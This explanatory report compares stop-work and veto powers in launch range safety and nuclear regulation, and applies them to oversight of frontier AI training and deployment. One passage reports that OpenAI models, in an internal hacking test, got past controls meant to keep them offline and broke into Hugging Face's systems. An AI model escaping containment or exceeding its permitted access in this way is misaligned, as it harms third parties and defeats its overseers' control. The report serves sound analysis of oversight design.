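# Veto and stop-work authority in safety oversight of high-risk programs

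## What it means to advise, license, halt or terminate

In safety oversight, dangerous work is checked by people who are not responsible for getting it done. Nuclear plants, rocket launches, new drugs and offshore oil rigs all have some form of oversight, and the companies that build advanced AI have set up their own versions. The person or body that checks the work is the overseer, and the company or agency that does it is the operator. The two sometimes disagree about the same evidence, and what happens then depends on the overseer's powers, which range from writing a letter to bringing down a rocket in flight.

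### Four powers

Nearly all cases fall under four powers. Advice needs the most cooperation from the operator, followed by a license, a halt order and termination.

An advisory body may examine and recommend, but its conclusions bind no one, so its influence depends on whether the people it advises act on them. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards has advised US nuclear regulators since 1953 and became a statutory body in 1957. It gives its formal advice in letters. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, collected more than 1,000 of them in *A Compilation of Reports of The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (1985), including an opinion on the license for every plant in the country. In the foreword, the committee's chairman, David Ward, wrote that some had a major influence on the safety of nuclear power and that a few were perhaps better forgotten.

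A license is permission to do something that would be unlawful without it. Unlike an adviser, a regulator that issues licenses doesn't have to persuade anyone, but it still depends on the operator to apply, provide honest evidence and wait for a decision before starting.

A halt order requires the operator to stop something that is already under way or already permitted. The overseer can issue one based on its own inspectors' findings, without an application from the operator. But plant staff still have to shut the reactor down, and if they refuse, the regulator has to turn to fines, the courts and eventually the police. The ranking here counts everything the operator has to contribute, including evidence. If it counted only compliance, one could argue that a halt order needs more cooperation than a license, because the operator has to act, often at great expense, whereas it can obey a license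 refusal by doing nothing.

Termination means ending an activity by direct physical or technical action, without the operator's cooperation. Rocket launches are the standard example. According to the National Research Council's *Streamlining Space Launch Range Safety* (2000), the safety office at the Air Force's launch ranges can send a command that shuts down a rocket's engines so that it falls on a known, safe spot. The launch company's consent isn't needed at that moment, but the company had to cooperate earlier by fitting the rocket with equipment that responds to the command, because the range would not otherwise have approved the launch. A power to terminate usually depends on a power to refuse permission, exercised months or years before.

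Two more terms overlap with these four. A veto is any power to prevent a step that others want to take, whether by refusing a license or ordering a halt. Stop-work authority is the right of a worker, engineer or safety officer inside an organisation to stop a task they judge unsafe.

### Silence and the burden of proof

A license refusal and a halt order are equally binding, and a company that defies either one breaks the law. The two powers differ in their default, which is what happens if the overseer makes no decision. Work that needs a license waits until the overseer approves it, while work subject only to a halt power goes ahead unless the overseer stops it.

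US drug law shows the difference between a power to halt and a power to license. Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, a company had to file an application before it sold a new drug, but the application took effect automatically unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued an order against it. This system looked like licensing because it involved an application and a review, but it worked like a power to halt. When the overworked agency fell behind, drugs went on sale without its decision. Companies had filed 13,000 applications by 1962, according to the FDA's *Drugs and Foods Under 1938 Act and Its Amendments*. That year Congress began to require the FDA's affirmative approval (U.S. Supreme Court, 1973). The agency's historians link the change to thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects abroad, and describe it as a disaster that the United States narrowly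 averted.

Congress made much the same change for industrial chemicals in 2016. Manufacturers had long given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days' notice of a new chemical. According to the law firm K&L Gates (2016), the chemical could go to market if the agency failed to reject it in that time. Manufacturers still give this notice, but the agency must now make an affirmative finding before the chemical can be sold, according to the EPA's *The Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act* (2016).

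The choice between a license and a halt order also tends to determine who has the burden of proof. A company that wants permission must show that its work is safe enough, while an overseer that wants to stop the work must show that it is not. The NRC's *§ 2.325 Burden of proof* places the burden on "the applicant or the proponent of an order" unless the presiding officer orders otherwise. A utility therefore carries the burden when it applies for a reactor license, and the NRC's staff carry it if they later want to order the reactor to shut down. This makes little difference when the evidence is good, but whoever carries the burden tends to lose when little is known, as is the case with a new technology.

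A large part of the case for licensing AI is that ordinary enforcement penalizes a company after the fact, as Anderljung and colleagues pointed out in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They would still reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approval regulation of the most capable models, supports licensing more strongly, though it treats enforcement as a problem that past work has not solved. One difficulty it raises is that an applicant who bears the burden of proof supplies the evidence, and so has a reason to falsify it, either to hide bad experimental results or to get a quick approval. An overseer that can only halt work has to find the evidence itself, often inside a company that is reluctant to help.

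Waiting for approval also has a drawback, because overseers sometimes stop responding for reasons unrelated to safety. A lapse in federal funding, for instance, has led the NRC to cease normal operations, apart from critical safety functions and some designated projects. An applicant may have to wait until normal operations resume, while a plant that already has its license keeps running.

### Five questions to ask of any overseer

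The name of a power does not reveal how much use it will be in a dispute. Five questions get closer:

1. What triggers the power?
2. What is the default?
3. Who carries out the stop?
4. Who can override it?
5. Who can dismiss the overseer?

A trigger is the finding or measurement that allows or requires a stop. It can be a threshold fixed in advance or somebody's judgment, and OpenAI uses both. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes commitments under which a safety and security committee of the nonprofit parent's board can halt a release even where the thresholds would permit it. Fixed thresholds are hard to dispute when a decision is due, but they miss risks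 that nobody thought to measure. Judgment can catch more, though a company under commercial pressure will find it easier to influence than a threshold.

Termination differs from advising, licensing and halting because the overseer carries out the decision itself. A range safety office sends the command that ends a rocket's flight, whereas a nuclear regulator that orders a shutdown depends on the plant's staff to carry it out.

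An override is a higher authority's power to let work go ahead despite a veto. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends the safeguards that a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, so the group is an advisory body under the definitions above, however senior its members.

The fifth question has become more pressing in the United States. Removal protection lets a superior dismiss an official only for stated causes, such as neglect of duty. Congress gave it to the heads of many regulatory commissions so that they could refuse a president and keep their jobs. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court struck it down for the Federal Trade Commission by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) lists the NRC among the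 agencies whose commissioners now serve at the president's pleasure. The Court ruled on only one agency, however, and the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) more cautiously describes similar protections elsewhere as "on precarious legal footing". The difference between the two readings probably matters little to a commissioner deciding whether to defy the White House.

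The table gives short answers for five overseers. The first row follows the Air Force's rules as of 2000, and the last describes OpenAI's board committee.

| Overseer | Trigger | Default | Who carries out the stop | Who can override | Who can dismiss the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range safety officer | A rocket in flight endangers the public | Waits before launch; flies on after it | The safety office, by remote command | The wing commander, who holds full authority for public safety | The commander and the military chain above |
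| Nuclear regulator (NRC) | A weak application, or a danger found later | Waits without a license; runs on with one | The plant's operator | The courts, or Congress by a new law | The president, probably without giving a cause |
| Advisory board (reactor safeguards committee) | A project or safety question under review | Whatever the recipient decides | No one, unless the recipient acts | No override needed | The commission it advises |
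| Worker with stop-work authority | The worker's own judgment of danger | Work goes on | The worker and the crew | A manager who decides when work resumes | The employer |
| Company AI safety committee (OpenAI) | The committee's judgment, even below set thresholds | Not fully public | The company's staff | None in the published commitments | The nonprofit's board |

In the OpenAI row, the default is unclear because the company has not published what counts as a "safety and security" matter, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions wait for the committee's approval. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) made this complaint, and although it is a critic of OpenAI, anyone can check the point against the public record. The group also noted that every member of the nonprofit's board except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sat on the board of the for-profit company. Nearly all the people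 with power over the committee's membership are therefore directors of the company it oversees.

### Where an AI project can be stopped

The big decisions in a nuclear project are whether to build the plant and whether to run it. In an AI project, an overseer could step in at five points. The first two concern the training run, the computation that produces a model and often lasts weeks or months. An overseer could block the run from starting or halt it partway. The third point is internal deployment, the developer's own use of the model before or without any release. The fourth is release to customers or the public, and the fifth is continued service, the period in which the developer keeps the model running for them.

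Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned run on hold. Company safety policies commonly set separate conditions for halting development and halting deployment, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

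A license suits a gate, such as the start of a training run, internal deployment or release. Training already under way and a service customers already use continue by default, so stopping them takes a halt order or termination. A developer can, however, turn a long run into a series of gates by requiring new permission at intervals. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) goes partway towards this by proposing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The model must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, 2026).

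Most public argument is about release, which is also where the closest parallels with other industries lie. Anderljung and colleagues argued in 2023 that a license at that point might come too late, because a model could be stolen or leaked before deployment, and because a developer might never deploy it widely, preferring to use it in-house to produce inventions to sell. There has been a third reason since July 2026, when OpenAI's models, during an internal test of hacking ability, got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞 reported that the main model involved was a research model OpenAI had no plans to release. A regulator that could only refuse releases would have had no occasion to review it.

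Internal deployment deserves attention for a similar reason. The same outlet reported that at this stage OpenAI's models leave their isolated research environment and can access the internet, the company's source code and its staff's internal messages. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk.

The last stopping point, continued service, exists only while the developer keeps the model on computers it controls, where it can switch the model off for everyone. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with suitable hardware needs to run it. Once other people have copies, the developer can't recall them, so an overseer who wants to stop such a model has to do it before publication. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, delayed publishing one such model to allow more safety testing. Somatirtha's *OpenAI Pulls Brakes on Open-Weight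 AI Model* called the planned release irreversible.

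## Range safety officers and the power to destroy a rocket in flight

At US launch ranges, the range safety officer, also called the flight safety officer, has the power to end a rocket's flight. NASA's *Range Flight Safety Requirements* (2018) gives the officer authority to hold or abort a launch and to terminate a flight. Engineers worked out most of the method for terminating flights in the 1940s and 1950s, after several rockets had gone badly astray.

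### From flight plan to destruct command

Preparation starts well before launch day. Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, a history of the Apollo launch facilities, describes the procedure at Cape Canaveral in the 1960s. The Air Force, which ran the range, asked for the launch direction, the trajectory and the expected impact point. Rockets of the same model never fly identically, because of slight differences in their engines and propellant loads and changes in the wind, so the launch team calculated a corridor that a healthy rocket had a 99.73% chance of staying inside. About one healthy rocket in 370 would be expected to leave the corridor, which means the range accepted a small, known rate of false alarms.

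Once a rocket is in the air, the range follows it with its own tracking network. The range safety officer needs data that do not depend on the rocket's guidance system, because a fault in that system may be what sent the rocket off course. A rocket with a bad gyroscope can transmit readings that look normal.

A computer used the tracking data to display two points, the rocket's present position and the place it would hit if its engines stopped at that moment. The officer based the decision on the second point, the predicted impact point, because it can reach a town while the rocket is still above empty ground. By the time the rocket itself gets there, stopping the engines no longer helps.

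The display also showed destruct lines on either side of the planned path, marking how far the impact point could stray without endangering life or property. If the impact point crossed a line, or the rocket failed in some other way, the officer sent two radio commands. The first, the arming command, shut off the engines and readied the explosives. After a built-in delay, the second set them off.

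Each powered stage carried two command receivers and small explosive charges to split open the propellant tanks. The propellants would then mix and burn in the air, so that the rocket did not hit the ground with full tanks. Other designs use no explosives. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, calls ending a flight to protect the public "flight abort", and its legal definition of a flight safety system includes equipment that only cuts the engines and lets the vehicle land.

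### How much danger a launch may pose

The same office that draws the lines needs a measure of acceptable danger. The usual one is expected casualties, the average number of people a launch would hurt if one could repeat it many times under identical conditions. NASA counts as a casualty anyone whose injury requires at least a night in hospital. In its simplest form the calculation is:

E = Σ (P × A × D)

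P is the probability that the rocket fails and its debris lands in a particular place. A is the casualty area, within which the debris would injure anyone present, and D is the population density. The analyst multiplies the three for each place the debris could land and adds the results.

The US limit on expected casualties is 0.0001 per launch, or 1 in 10,000, counting toxic releases and blast as well as falling debris. Suppose a rocket has a 2% chance of dropping debris on a district with 50 people per square kilometre, and the casualty area is 0.001 square kilometres. The expected casualties are 0.02 × 0.001 × 50 = 0.001, or an average of one casualty per 1,000 launches, which is ten times the limit. LegalFix's *Section 417.107* gives that limit in an older set of FAA rules, and the agency kept the number when it replaced them. The Air Force had a stricter limit in 2000, when the National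 Research Council reported it as 30 in a million.

The company could meet the limit in this example by building a more reliable rocket, choosing a path over emptier land, or using flight termination. The Air Force's goal was a reliability of 0.999 each for the termination equipment on board and on the ground, or about 0.998 for the two together. If every failure in the example is a rocket straying off course, and a successful termination always keeps the debris out of the district, only about one failure in 500 still does harm, and expected casualties fall from 0.001 to 0.000002.

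An average can hide how severe an accident would be, which is a serious weakness in a safety measure. A 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring one person gives the same average as a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of injuring 100, though most people would regard the second as a different kind of accident. The FAA therefore also uses conditional expected casualties, the average number of people hurt if a given failure occurs. In the example this is 0.001 × 50 = 0.05, however reliable the rocket is.

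### The rocket that landed near Juárez

The Army could stop a rocket in flight before it had an independent person to do so. It tested V-2 missiles captured from Germany at White Sands Proving Ground in New Mexico. A V-2 followed a preset course that nobody could correct in flight, so engineers fitted a radio receiver that could cut off its fuel. White Sands Missile Range Museum's *The V-2 Program* (2020) records that operators used the receiver on the first flight, in April 1946, after 19 seconds. That November, another rocket began to gyrate just after launch. The operators let it clear the base's buildings and then brought it down inside the range.

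On 29 May 1947 the Army launched the first Hermes II, a modified V-2 meant to carry an experimental ramjet. The rocket should have tilted north, but it flew south over El Paso, Texas, and crashed just beyond Juárez, Mexico. It left a crater 24 feet deep and narrowly missed a store of mining explosives, but it hurt nobody.

The better evidence weighs against the popular story that the range safety officer tried to destroy the rocket and a project scientist physically held the officer back. White Eagle Aerospace, an aviation history site, tells this version without giving a source.

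That evidence centres on Ernst Steinhoff, a German guidance specialist who had worked on the V-2 during the war. Hunt's *Secret Agenda* (1991), a history of the programme that brought German scientists to the United States, says Steinhoff was stationed at a telescope a mile south of the launch site. His job was to warn the blockhouse if the rocket left its course, so that the blockhouse could cut the fuel. In describing the Army's counterintelligence inquiry into the flight, Hunt reports that Steinhoff saw the rocket going the wrong way but gave no warning because he expected it to land safely north of El Paso.

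Steinhoff (1971) gave a different reason in an interview 24 years later. The control system had failed after 15 or 20 seconds, when the rocket was already supersonic. According to the interview notes, Steinhoff could not save a house but could save a city block by letting the fuel burn, presumably because a rocket with empty tanks would do less damage when it hit.

The museum's history conflicts with both accounts. It puts the change of course near the end of the engine's burn, when the radio cut-off "had little or no effect", which implies that somebody sent the signal. A V-2's engine ran for about a minute, so if Steinhoff remembered the timing correctly, most of the fuel was still on board and a cut-off would have shortened the flight.

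Steinhoff probably saw the fault and chose not to call for the cut-off. Hunt and Steinhoff agree on this, and Steinhoff had little motive to invent it. His reason for not calling for it is less certain. Hunt's version is less flattering and includes an account of an inquiry made at the time, which is some reason to prefer it. The story of the restrained officer may come from another launch that Steinhoff described, in which a rocket passed about 150 feet from the observation post. A Navy enlisted man wanted to press the off button, and Steinhoff told him to keep his hands off it. That rocket landed at the end of an airfield and did no damage.

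Steinhoff's position was as much of a problem as the decision. White Sands Missile Range Museum's *White Sands Missile Range Hall of Fame Biographies* credits him both with work on guidance and with running the V-2's flight termination systems in 1946 and early 1947. The expert who knew most about the rocket also had to judge when it had gone wrong, and none of these accounts describes a line on a chart that settled the question in advance.

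### Taking the decision away from the launch team

The Army suspended firings until its Chief of Ordnance was assured that future missiles would stay under control. It then made Herbert Karsch flight safety officer. By Hunt's account, Karsch had shouted "It's a keeper" as the rocket took off for Juárez. In his system, as Time magazine described it a few years later, two observers watched each rocket through telescopes with curved lines mounted in front of them. One checked for drift east or west, and the other for drift north or south. If the rocket crossed a line, Karsch could cut off its fuel or, in a bad case, blow off its nose so that it fell nearby at low speed. A computer that predicted the impact point came next.

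Karsch still belonged to the organisation that was firing the rockets. The separation was greater at Cape Canaveral, where the Air Force had been responsible for range safety since the first launch in 1950 and NASA became one of its customers. In the Webb-McNamara Agreement of 17 January 1963, NASA and the Defense Department confirmed that the Air Force could require termination equipment on NASA's rockets as well as on military ones. The Air Force's authority lasted from liftoff until the vehicle reached orbit. A further agreement that June made NASA responsible for ground safety within its own space center but left flight safety with the Air Force, so NASA could not decide alone whether its Moon rocket was safe to fly over Florida.

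A long dispute over the Apollo spacecraft tested this arrangement. From March 1962 NASA's engineers in Houston asked to fly the spacecraft without a destruct system. They feared that a stray signal might set off the charges, or that the charges might explode during docking. The astronauts led the opposition to the system. The Air Force replied that a spacecraft could fall back onto the Cape, and that its manual required both engine shutdown and a destruct capability on every stage. Adolf Knothe, a range safety chief on NASA's side, concluded after months of calculations that there was "no absolutely objective answer to this dilemma".

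NASA also objected to the weight. A 120-pound destruct system would have required about 1,700 pounds of extra thrust, or weight cuts elsewhere in the rocket. In September 1964 the head of NASA's crewed programme formally requested a waiver, and General Leighton Davis, the commander of the Air Force's National Range Division, directed the range to grant it.

Knothe's remark suggests that the waiver may have been reasonable, but it was still an override, and it came years before any Apollo crew flew. An officer at a console has almost no time to consult a superior, but a decision about which equipment to install leaves plenty of time for pressure from above. NASA still had to persuade someone outside the agency, which took two and a half years.

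The officer's duty was to protect people on the ground, so NASA remained responsible for judgments about crew safety, including those that preceded the loss of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia. By 2000, according to the National Research Council, the launch company was responsible for the success of a commercial mission, and the Air Force was responsible for making sure that every flight could end safely if it failed. A safety office that shared responsibility for delivering a satellite would have a reason to wait a few more seconds before destroying a rocket that might be failing.

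The same council found that no launch accident in the US space program had ever killed or seriously injured a member of the public or a worker at the launch site. This record is impressive, although launching from empty coastlines accounts for some of it, and it was expensive to maintain. Lockheed Martin counted more than 18,000 requirements in the Air Force's safety manual and had to address 10,778 of them individually for its Atlas V rocket.

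### When software makes the decision

Newer rockets can terminate their own flights. NASA defines an autonomous flight safety system as onboard hardware and software that makes the termination decision and carries it out without help from the ground. The system's computer compares the rocket's position and condition with rules that engineers loaded before launch, and ends the flight if the rocket breaks one.

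People still make the important judgments weeks or months before the flight, when they write and approve the rules. The FAA's *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021) covers choosing which measurements to use, preventing abnormal flight over populated areas, and aborting before the safety system itself fails. The last applies to a rocket that is still on course but about to lose the ability to destroy itself.

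Automation removes the delay of human reaction and the need for a radio link, but it also removes the discretion that Steinhoff used twice, once badly and once, it seems, well. Software could have cut the engine of the rocket heading for Juárez, but it might also have cut the engine of the one that flew past the observation post, with less certain results. The case for automation is that a group with time to study the possible failures will usually choose better than one person with a few seconds to decide.

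A rocket may not break up promptly even when the destruct command is correctly given. On its first flight, from Texas on 20 April 2023, SpaceX's Starship rocket lost engines and steering and began to tumble, and its onboard system issued the destruct command. SpaceX later reported that the detonators had fired as designed. The charges opened the tanks but did not break up the structure, and, according to the company's chief executive, Elon Musk, the vehicle stayed in one piece for about 40 more seconds. Starship was over the Gulf of Mexico and the delay hurt nobody, but a rocket heading for a city could have travelled far in that time. SpaceX strengthened the system and requalified it before the second flight that November.

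On Starship's seventh flight, in January 2025, SpaceX lost contact with the upper stage before the stage had broken any of its destruct rules. The vehicle broke apart about three minutes later, and SpaceX concluded that the onboard destruct system had triggered autonomously and worked as expected. An officer who depended on data from the vehicle would have had little information for deciding whether to destroy it. But the debris fell through busy Caribbean airspace, and air traffic controllers had to divert airliners around it.

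Terminating a flight moves and reduces the danger but never eliminates it, so a regulator has to decide how much risk other people must bear. As launches became more frequent, the FAA chose to accept more risk to aircraft. *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris* (Head, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the agency had dropped a rolling limit intended to reduce that risk.

### The FAA's rules at the end of 2026

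The FAA's current launch rules, known as Part 450, took effect in March 2021. Larson, Ricketson and Wilde (2021) told launch companies in *Workshop on Advisory Circular (AC) §450.108-1 Flight Abort Rule Development* that the rules no longer require a flight safety system on every mission. A company must still protect against accidents that could hurt many people at once, but it can do so in any of three ways. It can use flight abort, demonstrate that the vehicle is reliable enough, or show that no reasonably foreseeable failure in any significant period of flight would cause more than 0.001 conditional expected casualties. The rocket in the earlier example, at 0.05, would be at 50 times that limit, so its operator would have to use flight abort unless the rocket had an excellent flight record.

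These rules also change who can end a flight. At a military range, an officer outside the company can do so, but at a private site such as Starship's, the company operates the abort system. The FAA exercises its authority earlier, by approving the company's methods and issuing the license. The public then depends on rules the company helped write and equipment it installed.

The FAA proposed three changes to Part 450 on 9 November 2026. Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026) describes them in detail. None is in force, and the agency is accepting comments until 9 December.

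The most significant proposed change for flight termination would let an operator switch off its abort capability for one phase of flight and switch it on again for a later one. At present, an operator may stop relying on abort only if, for the rest of the flight, abort would no longer materially reduce the risk and no key safety events remain. The FAA would apply those conditions to each phase separately. One safety argument for the change is that an armed destruct system carries its own risk, as the Apollo engineers pointed out. But the operator would have to prove that each phase without abort met the conditions, and that the system would come back on.

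Another proposal concerns the limits at which a flight must be aborted. Operators must set them so that conditional expected casualties from a rocket leaving its trajectory stay at or below 0.01 in areas the operators do not control. Some applicants have calculated separate figures for flights that are aborted and flights that stray without an abort, while others have counted only one of the two. The new wording would require a single average covering both outcomes. Applicants disagreed about the calculation for years, which shows that even a "measurable" trigger takes a lot of work to define.

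The third change would let operators skip a casualty calculation for vehicles that fall out of orbit naturally, if they show that the vehicle will break into small enough pieces. All three changes follow a 2025 executive order to streamline launch licensing. The US Department of Transportation's announcement, *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Supercharges American Dominance in Commercial Space*, promised no compromise on safety standards and a larger overhaul of the rules in 2027.

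### What makes the power usable, and what AI lacks

A range safety officer can destroy a rocket worth hundreds of millions of dollars without first having to persuade anyone, largely because the criteria for doing so were debated before launch. The trigger is a measurement showing that the rocket's predicted impact point has crossed a set line. The launch company can object to where the line was drawn, but it can hardly deny that the impact point crossed it.

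AI development has no equivalent of the impact point. Developers set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as OpenAI's "High" level, but a capability test shows roughly what a model could do and doesn't predict what it will do or whom it will harm. The expected-casualty formula needs a failure rate, a casualty area and a population map, and nobody has a reliable version of any of these for a new AI model. Independent tracking is also weak, because the developer runs many of the tests and controls access for the rest.

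Short deadlines also protect the officer from being overruled. Because the officer has only seconds to act, the range has to delegate the decision in advance, and a superior has little chance to intervene. Overseers of an AI training run have days or weeks, which lets them examine evidence but also gives executives time to overrule the person who wants to stop. Some AI failures, such as a model breaking into another company's computers, may happen too fast for a committee to respond. Rules written beforehand could help if someone can define a trigger that software can detect.

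AI is most like rocketry in that the machine can be stopped, and OpenAI has built a central system for doing so. Stopping a training run may do less damage than destroying a rocket, since a developer that has saved a copy of the partly trained model can resume the run later. But the developer decides whether to give the command, and no regulator can remotely halt a run in an AI company's data center.

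The biggest difference is whom the overseer works for. The Air Force officer at Cape Canaveral worked for a different organisation from the one launching the rocket, and had no responsibility for getting it to the Moon. The position of an AI company's safety staff is closer to Steinhoff's in 1947, because they work for the company whose model they may need to stop, and many of them helped to build it.

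## Nuclear licensing and shutdown orders

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission acts through licenses and written orders. Few US safety regulators have stronger legal powers, so its history is a good test of how much legal power alone can achieve.

### From license to shutdown order

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires a license to operate a commercial reactor, though the NRC does not license some government reactors. Companies traditionally needed one permit to build a plant and a license to run it. Since 1989 they have also been able to apply for a combined license, which lowers the risk of finishing an expensive plant and then failing to get permission to run it. In both systems the applicant has the burden of proof, and the NRC must have "reasonable assurance" that the plant will adequately protect the public.

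A license comes with conditions, including detailed operating limits called technical specifications. The license for the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, for example, allowed no leakage through the metal boundary that holds in the reactor's cooling water. If the operator found such a leak, it had to shut the plant down completely within 30 hours, without waiting for an order. Like a rocket's destruct line, such a condition sets the trigger for action in advance. The NRC keeps resident inspectors at the plants to check that operators comply.

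If an operator breaks its license conditions or a new danger emerges, the NRC can issue a notice of violation, impose a fine, or modify, suspend or revoke the license by an order under 10 CFR 2.202. The director of the NRC's reactor office can sign such an order without a vote of the commissioners. The operator has 20 days to answer and request a hearing. If safety requires it, the order can take effect immediately, and a request for a hearing does not suspend it.

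The company can ask the presiding officer to set aside the order's immediate effect on the ground that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". The NRC's staff have five days to respond to such a motion (eCFR). The reactor has to stay off while the company contests the shutdown. The NRC amended the rule to clarify the burden of proof in these disputes and the presiding officer's authority to hear live witnesses (NRC, 2015).

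### Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

Until 1975 the agency that licensed reactors also promoted them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave both jobs to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which was already developing nuclear weapons. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), a history sponsored by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, found that the AEC devoted most of its attention and resources to weapons and promotion, and the least to regulation. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan, 1997), an earlier volume written with Walker, repeatedly describes the AEC's effort to protect the public without making rules so strict that they would hold back the industry's growth.

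Those aims did not always conflict, since a serious accident would hurt the industry too. When they did, the same five commissioners had to decide between them, and outsiders could not easily tell whether they had given safety less weight. The best-known example was the AEC's 1956 decision to let a company build the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit despite the doubts of its own reactor safeguards committee.

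Congress abolished the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The NRC took over licensing and safety in January 1975, while weapons work, research and promotion went to a separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. Critics of the AEC's conflict of interest had wanted the split, and so had President Nixon, who hoped after the 1973 oil embargo that an agency devoted to licensing would approve plants faster. The NRC has been under pressure ever since both to be independent and to license plants quickly.

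### The earthquake error of 1979

On 13 March 1979, two weeks before the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC ordered five reactors to shut down within 48 hours. They were Beaver Valley 1 in Pennsylvania, FitzPatrick in New York, Maine Yankee, and Surry 1 and 2 in Virginia. The NRC's *Stress Analysis of Safety-Related Piping* (1979) traced the problem to a computer program that the engineering firm Stone & Webster had used to calculate stresses in the plants' pipes.

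An earthquake shakes a pipe horizontally and vertically at the same time. The program calculated the load from each direction of shaking and added the two, letting a negative load cancel a positive one. If horizontal shaking put a load of +10 on a pipe support and vertical shaking put a load of −8 on it, the program would give a total of 2. A support designed for that total could be far too weak, because the two loads may not peak at the same moment or act in opposite directions. Of the two accepted methods, adding the sizes of the loads gives 18, and taking the square root of the sum of their squares, √(10² + 8²), gives about 12.8.

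Beaver Valley's owner explained the cause at a meeting on 8 March and stopped the reactor the next day. NRC staff spent the following three days at Stone & Webster's offices checking designs. Nobody had found a broken pipe and there had been no earthquake, but Denton (1979), the director of the reactor office, concluded in the order to FitzPatrick that an earthquake could do enough damage to undermine the plant's backup safety systems.

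Denton put the chance of an earthquake stronger than each plant was designed to survive at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 per year, or between about 1 in 2,400 and 1 in 24,000 over five months. The NRC was still worried that a single earthquake might break the cooling pipes and also disable the emergency cooling meant to deal with the break. In its *Responses to Questions in June 26, 1979 Letter from Senator Gary Hart*, the agency judged the perceived risk to be at least as high as it had been at reactors similar to Three Mile Island's in the weeks after that accident. It had allowed some of those reactors to keep running.

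The shutdowns removed 4,107 megawatts of generating capacity. The Fort Myers News-Press article *Five large nuclear power plants being shut down* (1979) reported that the agency was not allowed to consider the economic and social effects of its safety actions.

The NRC lifted Maine Yankee's shutdown order on 24 May, after ten weeks. It allowed Beaver Valley, FitzPatrick and Surry 1 to restart in August, after about five months, while Surry 2 stayed shut for an unrelated repair. Maine Yankee's case shows the drawback of acting early, because engineers first thought the error was extensive there but later found that it affected only 19 pipe lines. By October the NRC had found the same error in about 20 other operating reactors and had ordered none of them to shut down. In most of those plants the error affected only a few systems.

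### Sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

The NRC can shut down a plant because of its operators' conduct, even without finding faulty equipment. On 24 March 1987 its regional office received information that control room operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had been sleeping on duty. NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) records that a week later the agency ordered Unit 3 to shut down within 36 hours. Unit 2 was already shut down for refuelling.

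Investigators confirmed the reports during the first stage of their inquiry. According to the NRC's *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company (PECo)*, operators had also played video games, read material unrelated to their work and sometimes left the control area unattended. In the order, quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*, the NRC also blamed management, writing that the company "knew or should have known" about the problem and had been unable to correct it. The NRC therefore lacked reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely. It did not have to show that a sleeping operator had caused, or was about to cause, an accident.

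Restarting the plant took much longer than shutting it down. The company had to identify the causes and submit a plan, which it revised in April 1988. The NRC's staff evaluated the plan that October, and the commissioners voted 3 to 0 to lift the order on 17 April 1989, just over two years after issuing it. The Los Angeles Times article *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* put the cost of the shutdown at about $250 million, far more than the NRC's fine of $1.25 million. Utilities could sometimes recover such losses from customers, but the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission refused part of the company's claim for replacement power.

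GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*, a 1989 review by the office that investigates federal agencies for Congress, found that the NRC had no criteria for what it or a utility should do after a shutdown. It also found that the NRC had issued eight notices of violation against Peach Bottom between 1970 and 1987, with penalties totalling $485,000. These penalties had evidently not fixed the plant's management, which makes the full shutdown easier to defend. But without criteria for restarting, a utility could not know in advance how long a shutdown order would last.

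### The order drafted for Davis-Besse

In 2001 the NRC had the same legal powers and a finished shutdown order for Davis-Besse, but it never issued the order.

The plant's reactor sits in a steel vessel. The vessel's heavy lid, called the reactor head, is six inches of carbon steel with a thin stainless steel lining. Sixty-nine tubes, called nozzles, pass through the head to guide the control rods. The cooling water in the vessel is under high pressure and contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but can corrode carbon steel.

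Between November 2000 and April 2001, operators of four other reactors found cracks in their nozzles. A lengthwise crack usually causes a leak that operators can repair in time, but a crack around the nozzle is more dangerous because the pressure could eventually shoot the nozzle out and let the cooling water escape. At the Oconee plant in South Carolina, two nozzles had cracks running about 165 degrees around, nearly half the circumference.

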